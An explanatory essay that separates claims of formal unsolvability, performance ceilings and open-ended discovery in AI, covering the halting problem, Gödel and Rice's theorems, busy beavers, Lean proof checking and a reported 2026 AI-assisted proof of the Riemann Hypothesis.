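# How to tell apart three claims about the limits of AI: unsolvable problems, performance ceilings and open-ended discovery

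## The three claims and the ideas needed to tell them apart

People who say that artificial intelligence (AI) "cannot" do something may mean at least three things: that no computer program can solve a certain mathematical problem in full, that the performance of AI systems will stop rising at some level, or that machines cannot make open-ended discoveries as scientists and mathematicians do. A sentence like "AI will never really do mathematics" can mean any of these, and a speaker can easily argue for one and then conclude another.

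*Formal unsolvability* means that it has been proved that no single program can correctly answer every question of a given type. For example, no program can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether that formula has a proof. Only a mathematical proof can support such a claim, because there are infinitely many possible programs and testing can't cover them all. Faster chips and better training data don't change the result.

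A *performance ceiling* is a level that a stated kind of AI system will not exceed with stated resources. For example, somebody might predict that language models will never solve more than 90 per cent of research-level mathematics problems for under $100 each. Supporting such a prediction takes repeated measurements over time and some reason to expect scores to level off. A single system that exceeds the predicted level refutes the prediction. Scores that stay flat support it only weakly, because the cause may be a *measurement ceiling*, which is a limit of the test rather than of the systems. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, for instance, a perfect system scores about 90 per cent.

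*Open-ended discovery* is a continuing process that produces new questions and concepts as well as answers to existing questions. Somebody who denies that machines can do this might grant that a program can settle a conjecture people give it, and still hold that no program could have come up with the idea of a gene and continued to develop new questions and concepts from it. This claim needs a philosophical argument about what a new concept is and why a mechanical process could not produce one, as well as cases to test the argument on. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed) would almost surely require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. In November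 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic produced a proof with the company's model, Claude. Somebody has to read the proof and judge what in it is new before it can count as evidence for or against the claim.

### Problems, instances and programs

In the theory of computation, a *problem* is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and an *instance* is one of those questions. "Is this whole number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of it (the answer is no, since 91 is 7 times 13). Everyday speech uses "problem" for both, which often causes confusion. The Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is commonly called a problem, but it is a single yes-or-no question. For any such question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Unsolvability in the formal sense therefore applies only to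 infinite families of questions, never to a single question of this kind.

Proving that no program can do something requires an exact definition of a program. The British mathematician Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A *Turing machine* has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol from a finite stock, and a head that reads one square at a time. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current state, a finite table of instructions specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter. The tape's length and the running time are unlimited. In this theory, a program is such a table, and Turing showed that one "universal" machine can read any other machine's table off its tape and carry it out. He modelled his machine on a person doing calculations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts, a "computer" in 1936 was somebody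 who calculated by rote for a business, a government office or a research establishment.

### Checking, listing and deciding

An example from first-order logic illustrates most of the distinctions that matter later. First-order logic (also called "the predicate calculus") is a formal language with signs for "for all", "there is", "and", "not" and "if". *Axioms* are formulas accepted as starting points. A *formal proof* is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The last line is the formula that the list proves.

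The formula for "if there is somebody whom everybody loves, then everybody loves somebody" has a proof. Its converse, "if everybody loves somebody, then there is somebody whom everybody loves", has none, because it is false in a world of two people where each loves only himself.

Suppose someone gives a program a list of formulas and asks whether the list proves the last one. The program checks each line against the axioms and rules, and it always finishes with the right answer. A problem is *decidable* if some program gives a correct yes or no on every instance, so proof-checking is decidable.

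Listing all the proofs is mechanical too. A program can go through every finite string of symbols, from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length, check whether each one is a proof, and print those that are. The program never ends, but it prints each proof after a finite time.

The obvious way to decide whether a given formula has a proof is to start the list and watch for the formula. If it has a proof, the program will find one and can answer yes. If it has none, the list goes on for ever and the program never has grounds for answering no. Such a problem is *semi-decidable*, meaning that some program confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever on a "no". Adding a second search, for small imaginary worlds in which the formula fails, would quickly settle the example of the two self-lovers. But some formulas fail only in infinite worlds, and on those the second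 search can run for ever too.

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proved that no program can close this gap. Provability in first-order logic is *undecidable*, meaning that no program gives a correct yes or no on every instance. A time limit does not help, because setting one would require a program that could calculate, from the formula, how long its shortest proof might be. Such a program would turn the search into a decision method, which Turing and Church proved cannot exist.

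A program can still answer a great many instances, including hard ones. The theorem rules out only a program that answers *every* instance, and it does not determine how many a particular program can answer.

A related idea applies to single statements. A statement is *independent* of a set of axioms if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. *Undecidability and unpredictability* (Müller, 2020) uses the classic example of Euclid's parallel postulate. For about two thousand years, people tried to derive it from Euclid's other axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found a consistent geometry, called hyperbolic geometry, in which the other axioms hold but the postulate fails, so no derivation can exist. Without the postulate or a substitute, the axioms do not settle whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

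Many writers, including Müller, also call such a statement "undecidable". "Independent" is the safer word because independence is relative to the chosen axioms, and adding the statement as a new axiom gives it a one-line proof. Independence and undecidability are related, though. If a consistent set of axioms that a program can recognise settled every statement in its language, the listing program would be a decision method, because it would eventually list either the statement or its negation.

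### How the negative results came about

David Hilbert wanted to rest all of mathematics on a finite, complete set of axioms that could be proved consistent. In a 1928 book with Wilhelm Ackermann, he also posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asks for a mechanical method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* is incomplete by constructing a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute. The decision problem remained open, and proving that no such method exists required an exact definition of a mechanical method. Church gave one in 1936 with a calculus of functions, and Turing independently gave another a few months later with his machines. Both proved that the decision problem has no solution, and Turing then showed that the two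 definitions pick out the same functions. (The best-known undecidable problem, the *halting problem*, asks whether a given computation by a Turing machine ever stops.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel had found Church's definition thoroughly unsatisfactory, but Turing's analysis convinced him. It allowed him to extend his own result to every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

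### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing's theorem is about Turing machines. To conclude that no mechanical method of any kind decides provability, we also need the *Church–Turing thesis* that anything a mechanical method can do, some Turing machine can do too. Here, a "mechanical" or "effective" method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity, and that yields its result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake.

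It is a thesis because one of the two notions it equates is informal. "Computable by a Turing machine" has an exact definition, but "needs no ingenuity" does not, and nobody can prove a claim about a notion that has not been made exact. Turing thought that all arguments for his thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The evidence for it is still strong. Every effectively calculable function that anybody has examined has turned out to be Turing-computable, and the many attempts to define effective calculation have all produced the same class of functions, despite taking very different approaches.

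The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that the thesis can be proved. On his account, a computation is a special kind of deduction, and first-order logic can express any mathematical deduction. Another of Gödel's theorems, the completeness theorem, shows that whatever follows validly in first-order logic has a proof there. A Turing machine can find every such proof (this is the listing program again), so it can do every computation. But the second step, that first-order logic can express any mathematical deduction, is also a claim about an informal notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing might have said the same about it as he said about his own thesis. Kripke's argument still relies on intuition, though it seems to do so at a better point.

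The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can achieve by rote. Writers on AI and the mind often take it to mean that a Turing machine can do whatever any machine can do, but neither Church nor Turing claimed that, and one can describe machines that do more. For example, a machine that took half as long for each step as for the step before would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time and could solve the halting problem. Whether the laws of physics permit any machine that can do more than a Turing machine is an open question. It has little bearing on present AI software, because that software runs on ordinary digital processors, and a sufficiently patient clerk could do each of their operations on paper.

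### Worst-case cost

The clerk is patient because the theory of computability ignores limits on time, paper and lifespan. In practice these limits matter a great deal. The simpler propositional logic has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all". A truth table can show whether one of its formulas is true in every case, using a row for each way of making the formula's basic statements true or false. This always works, so the problem is decidable. But every additional basic statement doubles the number of rows. Ten statements give 1,024 rows, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check the larger table.

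Computer scientists usually state a method's *worst-case running time*, which is the number of steps it takes on the hardest instance of each size. A problem is *intractable* if it is solvable in principle but the number of steps needed grows too fast for large instances to be solved in practice. Even when the worst case is bad, many instances can be easy. For example, a formula that begins "p, or not p, or" and continues with ninety-nine other alternatives is true in every case, which you can see without a truth table. The figure of 40 trillion years is for the truth-table method, and another method may be much faster on the formulas people care about.

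### Language models and agents

A *language model* is a program with a very large number of numerical settings. Its developers adjust these settings on a large amount of text until the program predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The program then writes by making such predictions repeatedly. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input. This repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

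A claim about a performance ceiling can be true of a bare model but false of an agent that uses it. For example, a model that gets a certain kind of proof right once in a thousand attempts is close to useless on its own. An agent that runs the same model in a loop with a proof-checking program may be quite useful, because the program rejects the 999 failed attempts, which use up only computing time.

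### What a proof checker certifies

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with the software that checks them. It began at Microsoft in the early 2010s, and a non-profit organisation now develops it. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks each proof line by line, much as in the example from first-order logic. It applies the same check whoever wrote the proof. Hindustan Times describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and the checker as an older, hyper-literal kind of program. In 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate a complicated new proof of his, and they did (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

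Lean's reference manual describes several ways to check a proof, some stronger than others. In the editor, two blue check marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The marks appear even if the proof of an imported result is incomplete. A further command prints every axiom the theorem depends on. It should print at most three standard ones, and an incomplete proof shows up as an extra axiom. For proofs from an untrusted author, the manual describes a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes down the statement separately, and the tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more independent checkers and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious.

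Even then, we have to trust Lean's underlying logic and trust that no bug affects all the checkers together. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a fault in the kernel that let it accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. According to the developers' post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture in arithmetic, brought the fault to light. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the fault, but Ramana Kumar, who found the Lean fault, showed that one file could exploit it and a separate bug in nanoda at the same time. In September the security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), got the blue marks for a few nonsensical lines by exploiting a flaw outside the kernel, in how Lean cuts up strings of text. These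 faults are reasons to use the stronger checks and several checkers, but hardly reasons to prefer a human referee.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Fortunately, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before anybody had a proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the people who checked the eventual proof used two separate tools to confirm that it proved exactly the version in Mathlib, and found that it relied only on the three standard axioms.

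A "no" from the checker is much less informative than a "yes", because it shows only that this particular list of lines is not a proof. The statement may still have another proof, and no program can determine in every case whether it does.

A proof checker's "yes" also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. The Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, and its author released no ordinary paper with it. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. By 29 November, one team had reportedly cut the code to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), so much of the original code may be unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million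 dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, none of which a proof checker can provide.

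## How to restate a claim so that it can be checked

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has passed the proof checkers but has not yet met the Clay Institute's rules, so whether the problem counts as solved depends on the standard you apply. People who say that AI "cannot" do something usually leave the standard out, along with most of what you would need to know to check the claim. Take "AI can't find security faults in software". The speaker may be thinking of a chatbot that missed a fault last week, or of a theorem about all possible programs. Six questions help to find out:

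1. Which systems does the claim cover?
2. Which instances does it cover?
3. What counts as success?
4. What resources may the system use?
5. With whom is the speaker comparing it?
6. What kind of "cannot" does the speaker mean?

Suppose the speaker settles on this claim: "No language model on sale today, working without human help on a budget of $100 per program, will find 90 per cent of the faults that three experts find in a week in these 50 programs." This version answers the first five questions, and the words "on sale today" suggest that "cannot" means "cannot so far". Anyone who can pay for the models and the experts can test the claim, which may well be false.

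### What the questions ask for

A claim can cover one version of one model, every model built to a certain design, or every possible program. A wider claim is harder to support and easier to refute, because one counterexample anywhere in its range is enough. The speaker also has to specify whether the AI may have human help. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the Riemann proof, chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. The proof refutes the claim that mathematicians could never find one with a computer's help, but not the claim that no computer could find one alone.

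A claim may cover a single question, a fixed list or an infinite family of questions. "AI can't settle open questions in mathematics" doesn't specify which. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, treat it as a claim about an infinite family. The language of mathematics can express infinitely many statements, so there will always be infinitely many that nobody has proved or refuted. Each is an instance of the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the accepted axioms. No program does this correctly for every statement, and Dean and Naibo take this as at least some measure of how hard it is to settle open questions in practice. That last step is debatable, because mathematicians work on a tiny selection of statements that somebody found interesting, and a family can be unsolvable as a whole even if every instance anybody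 cares about can be solved.

A standard of success may require a program to be right on every instance, to be right whenever it answers but allow it to leave some instances unanswered, or to be right most of the time. A program that lists all proofs and checks whether any proves a given formula meets the second standard. It never answers "yes" wrongly, but for many formulas it never answers. A claim that uses this standard also needs to specify how often the program must answer, because a program that never answers meets the standard. A claim that a program is usually right needs a percentage and a stated source of test questions, since a program that always answers "not prime" is right for about 92 per cent of the whole numbers up to a million.

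For a claim about mathematics, the person making it also has to specify whether the machine must decide if a statement is true or if it is provable. Dean and Naibo give the example of the statement that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. The consensus is that it is true, but if it is, those axioms can't prove it. A program that correctly reports "not provable" therefore leaves open whether the statement is true. For arithmetic, deciding truth is a much harder problem than deciding provability, so anyone who requires a machine to decide truth should check whether people meet that standard.

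Resources include time, money, memory, tools and the number of attempts. "It can't solve this" may be true for one attempt but false for a thousand, provided that someone can recognise the successful one. The human baseline must specify the same resources for people. It also needs the same standard of success, since "AI can't write a large program without a single mistake" is true of almost everyone too. A common error is to require the machine never to be wrong while allowing people occasional mistakes. Another is to compare a model's work in one afternoon with a whole profession's best work in a century.

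"Cannot" has at least four senses. In the logical sense, success would contradict a proven result. In the physical sense, the laws of nature rule success out. For example, a trading program in Sydney can't react to a price change in London within a hundredth of a second, because light takes longer than that to cover the distance. In the economic sense, success would cost more than anybody will pay, which may change when prices do. Sometimes "cannot" only means that no system has succeeded so far. People often have evidence for this last sense but state their conclusion as if success were logically impossible.

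### Four logical forms

Many disputes turn on the order of two phrases, "every program" and "some instance". Let M stand for a program and x for an instance, and let S(M, x) mean that M succeeds on x by whatever standard the speaker has chosen. H(x) means that people succeed on x. The signs ∀, ∃, ¬ and ∧ mean "for every", "there is", "not" and "and". Most "cannot" claims then have one of four forms:

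- (A) Every program fails on some instance: ∀M ∃x ¬S(M, x).
- (B) Some instance defeats every program: ∃x ∀M ¬S(M, x).
- (C) People solve some instance that defeats every program: ∃x (H(x) ∧ ∀M ¬S(M, x)).
- (D) No program solves the whole class within a stated budget b: ¬∃M ∀x S(M, x, b), where S(M, x, b) means that M succeeds on x within b.

Formal unsolvability has form A. For example, Turing and Church proved that every program gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on some formula of first-order logic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose defend a weaker claim than C, that for every program there is some instance that people solve and the program doesn't. The instance may differ from program to program.

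C implies B, because if there is an instance that people solve and every program fails on, then there is an instance that every program fails on. B implies A, because if every program fails on the same instance, then each program has an instance it fails on.

Neither step works in reverse. B doesn't imply C, because people may also be unable to solve the instance that no program can solve. Suppose the range of systems is programs running on real computers, and the task is to write out the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of π. That is far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer or person could record them all.

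To see that A doesn't imply B, imagine a world with only three machines and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Machine 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Machine 3 | right | right | wrong |

Every row contains a "wrong", so every machine fails on some question and A is true. B is false because no column contains only "wrong", and each question has two machines that get it right. Suppose people get all three questions right. They then beat each machine on some question, but C is still false because there is no question that people get right and every machine gets wrong. So whichever machine you pick, people may be able to beat it on some question, even if for each question people can answer, there is a machine that can answer it too.

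A fourth machine that took a majority vote of the other three would get every question right, so adding it to the table would make A false. This is why the word "every" in A matters. The theorem of Turing and Church covers all programs, including those that take votes among other programs, so each combination fails on some formula of its own. Form A also needs infinitely many instances to hold for all programs, because for any finite list of questions with definite answers, some program contains the right answers.

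D has the same logical form as A, with a budget added. A implies D for the same class of instances, whatever the budget, because a program that fails on an instance with unlimited time also fails on it with limited time. D does not imply A. For example, no Turing machine can always tell whether a string of digits contains a 7 if it is allowed only half as many steps as the string has digits, but a machine that reads the whole string can. If a machine correctly answers "no" for a 1,000-digit string within 500 steps, it has left some digits unread. If one of those unread digits were changed to a 7, the machine would go through exactly the same steps and wrongly answer "no" again.

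### Being right without knowing the answer

Forms B and C have a problem when the instance is a single yes-or-no question with a definite answer, such as whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. If success only means printing the right word, some program succeeds, because either the program that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is correct.

The same holds for lists of questions. Each of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems can be put as a yes-or-no question, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of answers. For each set, there is a program that prints it. If all seven questions have definite answers, one of these programs prints the correct set, and this was already true in 2000, when nobody had solved any of the problems.

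Few people would credit that program with knowing the answers. You would have to solve the problems yourself to pick it out from the other 127, and its output gives you no reason to believe it. The output also has no connection with the subject matter, since the program that prints "yes" does so whatever you ask and is therefore wrong about every false conjecture. A program with some knowledge of the subject would do better than that on other questions of the same kind, or would give reasons that somebody could check.

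This is why mathematicians want more than a yes-or-no answer. Arthur Jaffe, who announced the prizes, describes them as awards for a proof or a counterexample, so a "yes" without a proof would not win one.

Asking for a proof rules out the two one-word programs, but it does not remove the difficulty. Any proof that a person can write down is a finite text, and for every finite text there is a program that prints it. If the speaker means "every program" literally, and success means producing the right text, then C is false of every question that people can answer in writing, because a program that prints the answer is a counterexample. A claim about a single question is worth disputing only if the speaker narrows the range of systems, for example to programs whose makers did not already have the answer.

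### What successes and failures can establish

If even one system in the stated range solves a question by the stated standard, claim B or C is false for that question. The speaker may still be right about another question, but then has to say which one.

No number of successes refutes claim A, because it requires only one failure from each program, and a program that is right on a billion instances may fail on the next. To refute it, someone has to produce a program and a proof that the program is right on every instance. This is easy for the problem of testing whether a whole number greater than 1 is prime. The program divides the number by every smaller whole number except 1, and the number is prime if there is always a remainder. Since claim A requires only one failure from each program, it also gives no grounds for predicting that a system will fail on a particular question.

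Failures alone do not prove any of the four forms if "every program" means all possible programs. Nobody can test them all, and a program that has run for a year without an answer may produce one the next day. Failures can still support a forecast if well-funded teams have tried many different methods on a problem for years and have stopped getting closer, though how strongly is a matter of judgement.

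Narrower claims are easier to settle. If a claim covers three named models and fifty fixed questions, with a budget of $100 a question, somebody can run every model on every question. Apart from chance variation between runs, the results show whether the claim is true, so no theorem is needed.

### Alain Connes's remark about the Millennium problems

On 24 May 2000, at a meeting in Paris, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes for solving the seven Millennium problems. The institute says one aim of the list was to make the public aware that the frontier of mathematics was still open. Mint quotes the French mathematician Alain Connes, one of the four people who selected the problems, as saying that people sometimes have the wrong idea of mathematics and "think that it will be overtaken by computers". He said the Millennium problems "are totally inaccessible to computers".

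Connes's remark clearly answers only the question about instances, since it covers seven named problems. It therefore can't be defended with a theorem of form A, which is about an infinite family and doesn't tell us that any of these seven is out of reach. "Computers" could mean the machines of 2000 or every machine that will ever exist, and it might or might not include machines with mathematicians working at them. Connes named no budget, although "totally" suggests that a bigger one wouldn't help. He was presumably comparing computers with mathematicians, but in 2000 it was also a forecast that mathematicians would succeed. "Inaccessible" fits any of the four kinds of "cannot".

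It is harder to tell what he would have counted as success. Lichfield (2000), in *$7m reward to solve maths puzzles*, reported another of his remarks from the same conference. Every discipline in mathematics has a Mount Everest that nobody has climbed, Connes said, and from the top "we shall understand a lot of things which are now out of reach". So he may have been thinking of understanding as much as of proofs. That leaves at least five readings:

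- The computers of 2000, with the software of 2000, could not solve these problems. This is almost certainly true, and nothing that a later system does can refute it.
- No mathematician will ever solve any of them with a computer doing an essential part of the work. A single solution refutes this, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appears to be one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.
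- No computer will ever solve any of them on its own. Here the evidence is less clear. Mint describes a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, that the AI company OpenAI announced in September 2026 as the work of an AI model over 88 hours. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.
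- People will solve at least one of them that no computer ever will, which is form C. Grigori Perelman supplied the human half with his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, released in 2002 and 2003. The other half has become hard to test, because the proof is public and any new language model may have been trained on it.
- Computers will not give us the understanding that makes the problems worth solving. A proof checker can't refute this, since it certifies only that the proof is correct.

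Whether the Clay Institute pays out will not decide between these readings. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not made up its mind, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The same article quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who used Connes's mountain to make a different point. She compared the AI-generated proof to a helicopter that could fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. If mathematics is the climbing, no machine-made proof can count as success, and no future result could refute the claim that machines don't do mathematics. Connes, however, praised the view, which a helicopter passenger gets too. On his terms, the proof matters if it helps mathematicians understand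 more. So far there is little sign of that with the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge himself warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports. This may change as people work through the proof.

"Totally inaccessible to computers" probably means that computers could never help solve these problems. If so, Connes was wrong. His words about the view from the summit suggest a more careful claim, which is still open. Anyone defending it should say that it is about understanding, and what would show that mathematicians had gained that understanding.

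## What computability theory proves and when it applies to an AI system

Computability theory has several theorems about what no program can do, and most of them rest on one short argument about programs that run for ever. The details of this argument matter because people who apply it to AI systems usually copy its construction but sometimes drop one of its conditions.

### The halting problem

An instance of the halting problem is a program P together with an input x, and the question is whether P, started on x, ever stops. The problem is semi-decidable, since you can run P on x and answer "yes" if it stops. To show that it is undecidable, suppose somebody has written a program H that answers every instance correctly in finite time. Programs are texts, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. We can therefore use H to write a new program D, which takes the text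 of any program P and does the following:

1. D runs H on the question "Does P stop when its input is its own text?"
2. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "no", D stops.

Now we give D its own text as input. If D stops, H must have answered "yes", because H is always right. But D loops forever when H answers "yes". If D doesn't stop, H must have answered "no", but D stops when H answers "no". Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

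For any real candidate, the same construction gives a D that the candidate gets wrong. For example, one candidate might run P for a million steps, answer "yes" if P has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "no". The D built from this candidate needs more than a million steps, because it has to run the candidate's million-step test first. The candidate therefore answers "no", but D does stop, so the answer is wrong. A candidate with a much higher limit would get this D right but would get its own D wrong.

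So the theorem has form A: every program fails on some instance. It can't have form B, because each instance is a single yes-or-no question.

### Gödel's first theorem

A *theory* here is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel's theorem applies to a theory T under three conditions:

- T is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A program can recognise T's axioms, and can therefore list T's proofs.
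- T contains enough arithmetic to confirm any finished computation. If a program outputs 1 on some input, T proves that it does, and also proves that it doesn't output anything else.

Under these conditions, the language of T contains a statement that T can neither prove nor refute.

Gödel's proof came before Turing machines and needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency. The logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. Turing's construction gives a short proof, which uses a program G. G takes the text of a program P and searches T's proofs for the statement "P outputs 1 when its input is its own text" or for the negation of that statement. If G finds a proof of the statement, it outputs 0. If it finds a proof of the negation, it outputs 1.

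When G is run on its own text, it searches for a proof in T about its own output. If it finds a proof that G outputs 1, it outputs 0. T can prove that G does so, and therefore also proves that G does not output 1, which makes T inconsistent. If G instead finds a proof that it does not output 1, it outputs 1, which T can also prove, so T is again inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, G finds neither proof and searches for ever. The statement "G outputs 1 when its input is its own text" is therefore independent of T. Because G never outputs anything, the statement is false, and its negation is true but can't be proved in T.

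The theorem needs all three conditions. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so it leaves nothing open. The version Müller quotes doesn't explicitly state the condition about recognising the axioms, but the theorem fails without it. If you take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the theory is consistent and settles everything, but no program can recognise its axioms. The condition about arithmetic matters because Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, settles every statement in its language.

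This theorem also has form A, with theories in place of programs. Every such theory leaves some statement open, but no statement is open in all of them, because you can add it or its negation as an axiom. The new theory then has an open statement of its own. (Some philosophers think people can always see the truth of that statement, which would set them apart from machines. That needs premises the theorem doesn't supply.)

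### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs output. It covers every property of programs that meets two conditions:

- The property depends only on outputs. If two programs give the same output on every input, and run for ever on the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does.
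- Some programs have the property and some lack it.

No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof uses a program N that runs forever on every input. We can assume that N lacks the property, because if N has it, the same argument works for the opposite property. Some other program, A, has the property. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, ignores the result, and then runs A on whatever input the new program was given. If M stops on i, the new program has the same outputs as A, so it has the property. If M runs forever on i, the new program never outputs anything, like N, so it lacks the property. A program that could decide the property could therefore be used to decide the halting problem.

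The property "outputs the word *fire* on some input" meets both conditions. "Is more than 100 lines long" and "stops within 50 steps on the input 7" fail the condition about outputs, and both are easy to decide. Whether a neural network ever reaches a certain internal state also fails that condition, because two programs can produce the same outputs while passing through different states. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) lists this question among those that Rice's theorem covers, but proving it undecidable requires a separate argument.

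Rice's theorem has form A as well, with programs as the instances.

### Busy beavers

The busy beaver function shows how a problem can be unsolvable in general while people keep solving instances of it. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962. It is defined for Turing machines that have n states and use only the symbols 0 and 1. When these machines start on a tape full of 0s, some stop and some run for ever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the stopping machines takes.

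For two states, a machine with these four instructions holds the record:

- In state A, reading 0: write 1, move right, enter state B.
- In state A, reading 1: write 1, move left, enter state B.
- In state B, reading 0: write 1, move left, enter state A.
- In state B, reading 1: write 1 and stop.

It stops after six steps. The bold symbol marks the square under the head.

| Step | State and symbol read | Tape afterwards |
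|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | A, 0 | 0 0 1 **0** |
| 2 | B, 0 | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | A, 1 | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | B, 0 | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A, 0 | 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | B, 1 | 1 **1** 1 1 |

There are 6,561 two-state machines. To prove that S(2) = 6, you have to show that any machine still running after six steps will run for ever. The other known values are S(1) = 1, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870.

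No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, you could decide whether any n-state machine stops on a tape of 0s by computing S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop. This would solve the whole halting problem, because for any program P and input x there is a machine that starts on a tape of 0s, writes x on it, and then runs P. A computable upper limit on S(n) would also solve the halting problem, so S(n) exceeds every computable function of n for infinitely many n.

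None of this shows that any particular value is impossible to determine. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved the value in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They collaborated through bbchallenge, an online project that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 and whose contributors mostly have no academic post. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789.

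The machines that stop were easy, since a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the others, the team wrote "deciders", programs that each prove that a large family of machines runs for ever. Most of the deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, includes no stopping one, and can't be left by any step of the machine. If such a set exists, the machine never stops. None of the deciders worked on the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq that covers all the machines. Coq is a proof checker like Lean, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the deciders. A leading conference on the theory of computing has since accepted the paper, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026).

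The six-state case will be much harder. One six-state machine is known to stop, but only after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. For some other six-state machines, nobody yet knows whether they stop, and Blanchard and colleagues believe the question is mathematically hard.

With more states, a machine can test a famous conjecture. One 25-state machine looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It runs for ever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who determines S(25) has to settle that conjecture. Another, with 744 states, stops only if the Riemann Hypothesis is false.

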